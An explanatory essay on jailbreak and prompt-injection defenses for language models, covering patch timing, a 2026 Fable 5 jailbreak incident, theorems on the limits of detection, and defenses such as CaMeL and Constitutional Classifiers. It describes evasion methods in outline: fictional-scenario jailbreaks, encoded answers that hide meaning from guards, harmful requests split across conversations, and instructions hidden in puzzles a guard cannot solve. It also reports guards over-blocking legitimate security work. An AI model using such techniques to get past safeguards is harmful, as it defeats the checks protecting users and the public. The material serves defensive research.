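The dataset also made self-labeling easier than it would be on most real traffic. About one prompt in six was a jailbreak, so false alarms were a tiny share of the prompts the detector labeled as jailbreaks and trained on. In the earlier example of a million requests with 100 malicious ones, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Ten of every eleven prompts labeled as jailbreaks would be harmless, and retraining on those labels could make the detector worse.

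Piet and colleagues built a second system to detect new kinds of jailbreak without labeled examples. It separates the suspected jailbreak from its accompanying question, attaches the jailbreak to several questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a language model answers them. A universal jailbreak must work across different harmful questions, so the system tests for a property that is close to an invariant.

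It found some computer-generated attacks that the retrained detector had missed. But at a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks in the main dataset, while the retrained detector missed 0.2%. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could then add new attacks to the training data.

These results come from jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and shared publicly in 2023. Piet and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know about the detector or try to evade it. Their work shows that a defender can keep up as popular jailbreaks change over time, which is easier than keeping up with a program that tests hundreds of variants against the current detector.

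### How fast does a patch have to be?

Suppose a jailbreak works for L days before the developer blocks it, and attackers then need D days to find the next one. Each cycle lasts L + D days, so the system is exposed for a share of the time equal to

L / (L + D).

This formula assumes that attackers start looking for the next jailbreak only when the current one stops working. If they search continuously, several jailbreaks can be open at once. If new ones turn up at random, every D days on average, and each patch closes only one, the share becomes 1 − e^(−L/D).

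| Days until the patch (L) | Days to find the next jailbreak (D) | Exposure if attackers wait for the patch | Exposure if they keep searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 71% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

Patching in half a day instead of five days reduces the exposure from 71% to 20%. A broader patch, which forces attackers to spend 20 days on the next jailbreak instead of two, reduces it further to 2.4%. To get the same result by speed alone, the developer would have to release each patch within 72 minutes. However quickly the developer adds a narrow signature, it does little good if an attacker can evade it in an afternoon.

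L also includes the time before anyone notices the attack. If an attacker keeps a jailbreak quiet for 30 days and the developer then patches it in half a day, L is 30.5 days. Even with D at 20 days, the system is exposed about 60% of the time.

A defense that rarely fails can still be inadequate against some kinds of harm. Blocking spam 97.6% of the time would ruin most campaigns, because a spammer needs to get through every day. Someone who wants one set of dangerous instructions needs to get through only once and can keep the answer after the developer fixes the flaw.

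### The Fable 5 patch

In June 2026, Anthropic had to patch a jailbreak under unusual pressure. It had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one.

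On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

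Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior described in Amazon's report. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, the safeguards now block that specific technique in over 99% of cases, and in the rest, the model may produce information too vague to help an attacker. The system passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8 and tells the user.

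The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how much more often. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, so the change broadened matching criteria that were already broad.

The episode shows that a developer can block a known technique almost completely within three weeks. The suspension eliminated the exposure in the meantime, but only by taking the model away from everyone, including people who used it to defend their own systems.

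The 99% figure covers a single technique, so it doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find another. Four weeks after Fable 5 returned, FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, whose tests found no universal jailbreak of the model. But Anthropic knew of none before the patch either, so this result can't be credited to the new classifier.

There may also have been little to fix. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic showed the report on the jailbreak to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who said the company was not paying her. She argued that the prompts were ordinary defensive requests and that blocking them would make the model worse at fixing bugs (quoted in Willison, 2026).

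Any guard that reads only the text will have difficulty here, because a company's security team and a criminal may ask for the same vulnerability in the same words. Anthropic acknowledges that for many such tasks, the difference lies in who is asking and whether they have permission. More examples would not help a classifier learn a difference that the prompts do not contain, so blocking more attackers also means blocking more defenders.

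### Which jailbreaks should developers fix first?

The US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and they had no shared scale to settle the question. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes another dispute that month, in which a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

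Anthropic has since published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others can find it. For the most severe jailbreaks, the company promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

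A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, however well it works. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover it then would have been severe, but it would score 0 today because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell. The same model answer can therefore become less dangerous as other tools improve.

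Anthropic has an interest in a scale that would rate the jailbreak behind the suspension as minor, although Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale. Some ranking still seems necessary, because a company that treated every report as an emergency would patch many trivial jailbreaks, and each patch could block more harmless requests.

Developers also need people to report jailbreaks. Anthropic has opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Such reports can shorten L considerably, especially for jailbreaks that an attacker would otherwise keep secret.

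Bounty programs that pay for jailbreak reports give a rough idea of whether jailbreaks are becoming harder to find. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that the number of working bypasses fell from 130 to 91 to 11 over successive Anthropic releases. This suggests that the company's newer models resist more of the techniques that worked on earlier ones. However, the last count comes from the newest model's first day, so it would probably have risen with more testing.

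### Old jailbreaks that still work

A patch can help only if the developer makes one. In May 2026, FAR.AI researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The model refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried an unmodified jailbreak that someone had written for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. The jailbreak worked on all of their test requests, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism.

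Using this jailbreak took about 15 minutes of work. The researchers developed two attacks of their own, which took about 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

Struppek and colleagues point out that a developer cannot patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded. People can also run these copies without any guard. For these copies, L has no upper limit, so the exposure approaches 100% no matter how long the next jailbreak takes to find.

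But the researchers ran their tests through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added a guard at any time. The jailbreak was public and they used it unchanged, so even a simple string match could have stopped it. An attacker could soon have reworded it, but that would have taken more effort than copying a post from social media.

A similar complaint concerns Anthropic. In April 2025, CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security flaws, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). The note describes a technique called Inception, in which a user asks a model to imagine a fictional scenario and then adapts the scenario until the model ignores its safeguards. Cullen, who wrote the note, credits the researcher David Kuszmar with reporting Inception.

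Kuszmar's *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (July 2026) described several such techniques that worked on nearly all major language models, and called for companies to slow deployment. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (December 5, 2026), a Greek news report, adds that two of the techniques worked on Claude and that Anthropic had marked Kuszmar's reports as "resolved". Kuszmar says he tried Inception again shortly before Anthropic's stock market launch and that exactly the same prompts still worked. He also says the company has not answered his emails.

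If Kuszmar's account of his own test is correct, Inception worked on Claude more than 19 months after CERT/CC made the technique public, even though identical prompts are the easiest for a signature to block. Anthropic may never have fixed the problem, or it may have fixed it in one model and let it return in a later one. A developer can guard against both by saving every reported prompt and testing each new release on all of them.

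## Is there a proof that recognizing attacks must fail?

Several theorems limit what defenders can expect from a detector meant to end the need for constant patching. The first came from Fred Cohen, who had demonstrated an experimental computer virus at a security seminar in November 1983. He set out the argument in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) and published it in *Computer Viruses* (1987).

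Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose a perfect detector exists. Given any program, it always finishes and correctly reports whether the program is a virus.
2. Someone could then write a program that runs this detector on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict. If the detector reports a virus, the program exits without infecting anything. If the detector reports no virus, the program infects another file.
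3. Both verdicts are wrong. The detector has either flagged a program that never infects anything or cleared a virus.
4. A perfect detector therefore cannot exist.

Cohen used similar reasoning to prove that no procedure can always tell whether two versions of an evolving virus are equivalent. This matters for signatures because a match is supposed to mean that a new file is another version of a known virus.

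The result does not depend on the self-contradicting program. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) derives it from Turing's proof about programs that never finish. Adding an infection step to the end of a program that cannot infect files produces a program that acts as a virus only if the original part finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this impossibility to any property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack.

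These proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so a detector could in principle run a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would mean it was repeating itself forever. But even 16 kilobytes of memory, or 131,072 bits, has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so the check could take far too long to be practical.

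### Can researchers always detect a virus they already have?

Cohen's theorem means that every detector gets some program wrong, but another detector may get that program right. In one of Cohen's examples, a virus marks infected files with 1234567 in the first line, so a check for that line stops it. An attacker who knows about the check can change the mark to 123456. Cohen concluded that no scheme can detect every virus, although each virus can be detected by some scheme.

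Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, proved that the first half of this conclusion fails if the detector may not make any errors. The two results differ in the order of their terms:

- **Cohen:** for every detector, there is a virus that it does not detect perfectly.
- **Chess and White:** there is a virus that no detector detects perfectly.

Chess and White count all the forms of a polymorphic virus as one virus. They describe a virus that, for any detector, has at least one form that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector calls it clean. Even researchers who had a copy of this virus and understood it completely could not write an error-free detector for it.

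The proof also works under a looser standard, which lets the detector give any answer for programs infected with a different virus, as long as it flags every form of this one and clears every uninfected program. The program that defeats the detector is either a form of this virus or uninfected, so the exemption doesn't cover it.

But Chess and White expected little immediate effect on real antivirus software. The error that the proof guarantees could be a false alarm on a program that closely resembles a virus but does not spread, and no user would object to that. Every widely used scanner already flagged some harmless files, and nobody worried about false alarms on programs that had never been on anyone's computer. They thought the main practical use of Cohen's theorem was to let researchers dismiss, without detailed study, any claim to detect every known and unknown virus.

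### Viruses of limited length

Spinellis (2003) considered a more realistic task, identifying the mutations of a known virus of limited length, and proved that doing this without error is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method that is always fast for any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them.

The proof uses a standard problem from this group, called satisfiability. Given a formula with N variables, each either true or false, the task is to decide whether any combination of values makes the formula true. There are 2ᴺ combinations. For 100 variables, a computer trying a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

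Spinellis describes a virus that tests one combination of truth values against a Boolean formula in each generation and records whether any has satisfied it so far. A program of the same form with the record set to "true" is a descendant of this virus only if some combination satisfies the formula. A fast, error-free detector could therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

Allowing false positives removes the difficulty. A detector could flag every program of this form, without checking whether it is a genuine descendant, in time proportional to the program's length. Spinellis thought users would accept such a detector.

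### Is malicious code too varied to describe?

Spinellis also asked whether viruses could vary so much that even good-enough detectors would miss real viruses or flag many harmless files, as very short signatures do.

Song, Locasto and colleagues studied a related question experimentally in *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (2007). Shellcode is code that an attacker injects into a running program through a flaw. Like an encrypted virus, polymorphic shellcode contains a scrambled part and a short routine, typically 30 to 50 bytes long, that decodes it. The researchers asked whether defenders with unlimited samples could build a set of signatures, or a statistical model, that covered all such routines.

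The researchers generated 10,000 samples with each of six existing tools and displayed the bytes as images, with one sample per row. Some tools left the same bytes in every sample, which appeared as vertical stripes and would make good signatures. But the stripes differed from tool to tool, so they could be used to identify a specific tool but not polymorphic code in general. The researchers also used a search program to find other short byte sequences that could work as decoders, and concluded that these were too varied to model effectively.

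This evidence is not a proof, and Song and colleagues say only that the task is "likely intractable by known methods". Their results also help explain why signatures still worked in 2007, because many attackers used tools that left recognizable traces. Song and colleagues expected signatures to become less useful but did not recommend abandoning them immediately.

They thought it more promising to model normal traffic and flag departures from it. But they also found that an attacker has a good chance of tailoring an attack to any given statistical model of normal traffic, so this would not be a complete solution either. Their experiments covered only the decoding routine, but an attack also has to exploit a particular flaw. Polygraph's designers had argued that exploiting the flaw forces the attack to keep some other strings unchanged.

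### If detectors worked, classifiers would too

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves what else would be possible if good detectors of adversarial examples existed, but it does not rule out such detectors.

Suppose a detector can either label an image or reject it. It is robust for an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Tramèr proved that such a detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2, with no increase in the error rate.

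The classifier receives an altered image x̂ within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier uses the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ until it finds one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because x itself is close enough. If it finds a different image x′, then

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

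so x′ is also within the distance where the detector's labels are reliable.

This classifier would be far too slow to use. For a CIFAR-10 photograph and ε = 8/255, the search covers changes of up to four steps in either direction to each of 3,072 color values. With nine options for each value, there are 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images to search.

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claimed results of 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier much more robust than any known at the time, which none of the papers mentioned. One detector supposedly achieved 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes with a total distance of up to 2.9. This implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that distance, where the best known classifier achieved 30%.

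Another detector reportedly performed well on handwritten digits under changes larger than the average distance between an image of one digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could often replace one digit with another, and no detector could be expected to notice the swap.

The most likely explanation is that the attacks in these tests were too weak. Most of the designers had used only fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors, including some that Carlini and Wagner tested.

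Some of the claims could still be true if a slow classifier can be much more robust than a fast one. Tramèr doubts this, because existing robust classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of data rather than computing power. Results for certified defenses also fit the theorem well. A certified detector achieved 37% accuracy at 8/255, while a certified classifier achieved 39% at 4/255.

The theorem also works in reverse, so a more robust classifier implies a better, though slow, detector. The theorem requires a measure of distance that satisfies the inequality above. It does not cover stickers placed on part of an image, and it would be hard to apply to jailbreaks, since an attacker can change every word of a request and keep its meaning.

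### Can a guard judge text by its meaning?

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues considered guards that judge a text by its meaning. Language models can write programs, so Rice's theorem implies that no guard can always determine whether a model's output is harmful. The researchers acknowledge that this result does not strictly apply to real systems, where texts and memory are limited.

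They therefore proved a second result for texts of limited length. If two friends agree that "It will rain on Thursday" stands for the code to a door, a stranger who reads the message cannot know this. Similarly, a user can ask a model to encode its answer, and a guard that sees only the encoded answer cannot determine its meaning.

The proof makes three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
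- The guard sees only the output and does not know which codes the user knows.
- An encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it.

Any text could then be the encoded version of a forbidden one. If even one text is forbidden, the guard has to block everything.

A real guard can avoid this choice by also reading the prompt, where it may find the request for a code. It can also block any output that looks encoded, although this would inconvenience people with legitimate reasons to encode text. Fixed disguises, including ciphers, almost never worked against Claude Fable 5 in Franco's tests. Developers can evidently stop many coded requests, even though no guard can recognize every possible code.

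Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no code. A user asks for harmless-looking parts in separate conversations and combines them into something harmful. Each answer may be acceptable on its own, so a guard that judges answers one at a time has nothing to detect. The researchers suggest treating the problem as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring.

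### Hiding instructions from a faster guard

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used cryptography to study guards that screen prompts. Their main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, however many processors work on them. A large quantum computer could break the original 1996 version, but cryptographers have since proposed versions that may resist one.

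The theorem also assumes that the guard runs much faster than the model it protects. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic because a developer with a trustworthy guard as powerful as the model could use the guard instead.

Under these assumptions, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is provably a model and a source of harmful prompts that the guard cannot distinguish from the harmless ones. Each harmful prompt reads like any other but hides its instructions in a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve and the guard does not.

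The theorem proves only that such a model could exist. The model in the proof looks for a hidden puzzle in every prompt, solves it and follows the instructions inside. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behavior may be contrived. Someone using an ordinary chatbot would have to tell the model to look for the puzzle, and the guard could detect and block that request.

Ball and colleagues reply that attackers have exploited seemingly artificial weaknesses before. In 2016, a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical let someone steal over $60 million through programs on the Ethereum blockchain. This precedent is a good reason to take the theorem seriously as a warning, but it does not show that current models have the weakness.

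PromptArmor uses a capable general-purpose model as the guard, so the assumption that the guard is much faster than the model it protects may not hold there. Two further theorems by Ball and colleagues cover more powerful guards, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. These theorems therefore describe a sabotaged model better than one that a user has tricked.

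Another theorem shows that a model's harmful outputs can be indistinguishable from harmless ones, even to a guard that checks them with more computing time than the model has. The proof constructs both the model and the definition of harm, so that whether an output is harmful depends on a puzzle hidden inside it. In practice, a guard can recognize many dangerous instructions by reading them, although real harm is sometimes hard to foresee.

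Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. Their theorems do not cover guards that examine the model's activations, such as JBShield and RTV.

### Why antivirus software was useful anyway

Companies sold useful antivirus software for decades after Cohen proved that a perfect version was impossible. Cohen's theorem shows only that every detector must make at least one error, and Evans points out that a detector could still be right nearly all the time. Cohen had already suggested in 1984 that defenders might accept some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch many others.

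The language-model defenses described earlier failed far more often than any of these theorems requires. Nasr and colleagues, for example, found ordinary weaknesses without using undecidable problems or time-lock puzzles. A much better guard could exist without contradicting any of the proofs, so the experiments are the stronger reason to doubt current guards.

Real attackers also have limits that the proofs don't include. Cohen's self-contradicting program has to run the detector, which is easy when the detector is antivirus software on the attacker's own computer. If the detector runs on a company's server, the attacker has to send it queries, and the company can charge for them, limit them or close the account.

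A defense can also slow an attack it fails to detect. Cohen considered a monitor that reports any program that uses certain services unusually often. A virus writer who knows the threshold can keep the virus below it, but the virus then spreads more slowly.

Other defenses avoid having to decide whether a program is malicious. An allowlist permits only approved programs, and checking the list is easy. Evans describes running a suspicious program with a temporary copy of the file system, so that any infection disappears when the program ends. This also discards the useful work of harmless programs, so a practical version would have to allow some changes and block others.

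Cohen and Evans seem to disagree about whether monitoring a program's behavior can stop every attack without error. Cohen argued that exact detection by behavior is also impossible, because a compiler that produces a new version of itself behaves like a virus but may be legitimate. Evans sees no theoretical barrier to a perfect monitor that blocks harmful actions, but assumes that someone has first defined those actions precisely. Cohen's compiler shows how difficult it is to write that definition.

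False alarms from a chatbot's guard, such as those from the Fable 5 patch, often do much more harm than those from antivirus software. The false alarms in Chess and White's proof affect strange programs that no honest person would have, whereas a chatbot's guard has to classify requests that honest people make.

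## Which defenses do not depend on recognizing the attack, and what are signatures still worth?

An operator can avoid much of this classification by limiting what a successful attack can do. The office with the pizza prankster could let only reception email the whole staff. The prankster then could not email everyone, however the message was worded, but the rule would also stop a colleague from announcing leftover birthday cake.

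Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the permissions its task requires. An allowlist of approved programs is one application. An AI agent that summarizes email needs permission to read messages but not to send them. If the agent lacks permission to send, a prompt injection in a message might still distort the summary, but it cannot make the agent forward the inbox to a stranger.

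### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Permissions are harder to set for an agent that does many kinds of work. A defense called Progent derives them from each request. If the user asks for a hotel recommendation, the agent might be allowed to search but not to pay for anything.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), divides the work between two language models. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), a planner decides what to do without seeing the results of tool calls, and a quarantined model reads those results but makes no decisions.

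Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a particular file. The planner works out the steps from the request alone: open the file, find the amount and payee, and make the payment. The quarantined model then reads the file and supplies the two values. If the file contains a hidden instruction to email the user's passwords, the instruction may affect the quarantined model's output, but it cannot add a step to the plan. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of information came from, so its policies can block a payment to an account number that appears only in the file.

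Dividing the work protects the agent's choice of task better than it protects the content it uses. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* distinguishes injections that give the agent a different task from those that feed it false information for the right one. A forged bill is an example of the second. A strict policy would block the payment, but it would also block payment of an honest bill unless the user confirmed the payee. If the user only wants a summary of hotel reviews, there is no payment to block, and a fake review can still make the summary misleading.

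*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested CaMeL and nine other defenses with five language models. The attacker, another language model, rewrote each injection over six rounds, using only each version's success rate as feedback. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, and attacks against it succeeded in at most about 2% of cases. PIGuard stopped every static attack in the same tests, but the rewritten injections succeeded against it 28% of the time when the agent used GPT-4o-mini.

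Six rounds is a small budget, and Nasr and colleagues' much longer search might have done better. But there is reason to expect CaMeL to hold up, because rewording an injection does not change where it came from. Ma and colleagues point out that this protection depends on correct policies. An attacker therefore has to find a mistake in the policies, which is probably harder than finding the right words.

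The main drawback is reduced usefulness. Even without an attack, agents protected by CaMeL completed only about a quarter to a half of their ordinary tasks, and on four of the five models CaMeL lowered this share more than any other defense. Progent lowered it by at most seven percentage points, but 7.7% of the adapted attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded. ROPE, which some of the same researchers developed, also tracks the origin of information and lowered task completion no more than Progent did.

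DRIFT combines limits on the agent's actions with a language model that judges whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. The adapted attacks more than doubled the static attack's success rate against DRIFT, but the rate was still at most 9% on the three main models. Attackers can try to mislead such a judge with new wording, as they do with a guard.

Much also depends on how precisely the user states the task. Some users in the benchmark asked the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address, which lets anyone who can edit the list choose the agent's actions. On GPT-4o-mini, adapted injections succeeded in 46% to 54% of such cases against three filters, because an injection could look like one more item on the list. Against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the rate was 11% or less. Progent and DRIFT often limited the agent to reading for such vague requests, which stops the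 attacker but also stops the agent from doing any legitimate item that requires more than reading. ROPE instead checks whether sensitive details, such as the payee, came from the user.

### Judging the answer instead of the attack

Limiting an agent's actions does not help when the answer itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon, but a guard can check the answer whatever trick the attacker used to get it. Generic decryption in antivirus software worked on a similar principle, since a virus had to unpack itself before it could do anything.

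*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guards that Anthropic built in this way. Developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every category. Programs translate and paraphrase these examples and combine them with known jailbreak techniques.

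Anthropic trained two classifiers on the results. One screens the user's prompt. The other checks the answer as the model generates it, estimating after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful. This lets it stop a harmful answer before it is finished. Developers can cover a new danger by adding a rule and generating new examples, without waiting for an attack.

These guards are trained on known attacks, and as with adversarial training for image classifiers, this prepares them mainly for the changes that developers thought of. But the constitution describes subjects, so the guards should depend less on the form of a jailbreak. In one test, Sharma and colleagues used 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques they had left out of training. A model with the guards refused over 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% without them.

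They also offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an earlier prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, or at least 3,000 by a cautious estimate. Participants had to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. One report seemed to, but its writer had benefited from a software error that let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the guard had flagged the answer.

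However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. A guard this strict is naturally hard to get past, but no company could sell a chatbot that refused almost half its users' requests. The later version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power, but it covered only chemical weapons. With the broader list of weapons, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. The bounty participants did not attack either later system.

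Sharma and colleagues argue that even an imperfect guard can stop a complicated project. Suppose the project has ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The researchers present this kind of calculation only as an illustration. A real attacker could ask again or look up a missing step elsewhere, and one jailbreak might work for every step.

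### Screening the whole exchange

Further testing revealed a weakness in having one guard read the prompt and another the answer. Attackers could scatter a request through a longer text, or have the model answer in coded language that a guard could not understand without seeing the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues' impossibility proof relies on the same limitation.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built a guard that reads the answer together with the prompt. The disguises also made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two attacks of this type. An attacker who got past the guards this way might therefore receive wrong instructions.

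Reading the whole exchange made the guard about 50% more expensive to run than the older pair. To reduce the cost, the researchers added a cheap first check that sends only suspicious exchanges to the full guard. In the final version, this check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that the protected model computes anyway. In one of their examples, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. When the probe's score is high enough, the system also runs the separate guard and calculates

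z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_guard.

It blocks the answer if z exceeds a threshold. Combining a probe with a guard works better than combining two guards, because the probe and the guard tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares four versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

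| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer guards | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One guard for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap guard, then full guard | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and guard | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

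If the older pair added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as it did in Sharma and colleagues' test, the newest version would add less than 1%. It would refuse about 500 of a million requests, far fewer than the 9,999 false alarms in the earlier example of a guard with a 1% false positive rate.

It is less certain how much harder the newest version is to attack. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability, which did not work for every one of the eight questions. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. Red-teamers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time at that rate, so the difference could be luck.

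Paid volunteers also may not be the strongest attackers. They found no attack that got the third system in the table to answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of work. Automated attacks such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking have since succeeded against deployed versions of these classifiers.

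This approach works best when almost nobody has a good reason to want the forbidden answer. It would not have settled the dispute over Claude Fable 5, because a description of a software vulnerability reads the same whether a defender or a criminal requested it. It also works poorly against most prompt injections. Paying a bill, for example, is an ordinary action that is harmful only if the user didn't ask for it, so limits like CaMeL's are more useful there.

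### Making attacks more expensive

A defense that attackers can beat may still be useful if beating it takes too long or costs too much. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known attack. The second took them over seven hours because they had to invent a new one.

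AISI attributes this progress to additional layers of defense, including safety training and real-time monitoring such as Constitutional Classifiers, and to companies' efforts to find and fix jailbreaks quickly. Three layers that each stop 90% of attacks would let only 0.1% through if they were independent, but layers seldom are, and an attacker can look for an approach that gets past all of them, as happened with combined image detectors.

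Better models alone have not brought the same improvement. In a public red-teaming competition, differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. A more capable model can even be easier to exploit if it handles a language or encoding that its guard does not.

Protection also varied by type of request and by company. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this work, AISI's Xander Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. For the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

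AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $1,400, up from about $33. A criminal group could easily afford that if it could find someone with the skill. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

More recent results do not clearly show that the time has kept rising. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks. That figure is not directly comparable with the seven hours for biological misuse, because companies protect some subjects more heavily than others.

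AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI fixed the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI later tried random combinations of known techniques and found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the remaining weaknesses probably took more skill to find.

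OpenAI has since strengthened the model's own refusals. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a substantial improvement, but a refusal rate on OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks does not measure how many hours an expert would need to find a new one.

### Accounts and identity

A company can also make attackers pay for their failed attempts. Suppose an attacker needs 198,000 queries, the number in the last row of the table, and the company closes each account after 100 suspicious queries. The attacker would then need 1,980 accounts, which would cost about $2,000 at $1 each. If an identity check raised the price of a usable account to $50, the total would be $99,000.

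An attacker who needs only a few dozen attempts would hardly be affected. Others could practice on a similar model elsewhere or use stolen accounts. Sender authentication for email has the same limitation, since a spammer who takes over a trusted organization's computer benefits from its reputation.

Knowing more about the user can also help when attackers and defenders would word a request the same way. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behavior for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, describes a tiered access program called Daybreak for vetted defenders. A security company that proves its identity may then get help that an anonymous user would not. The disadvantages are that users must give up some privacy and that the company may wrongly flag an honest researcher whose questions look suspicious.

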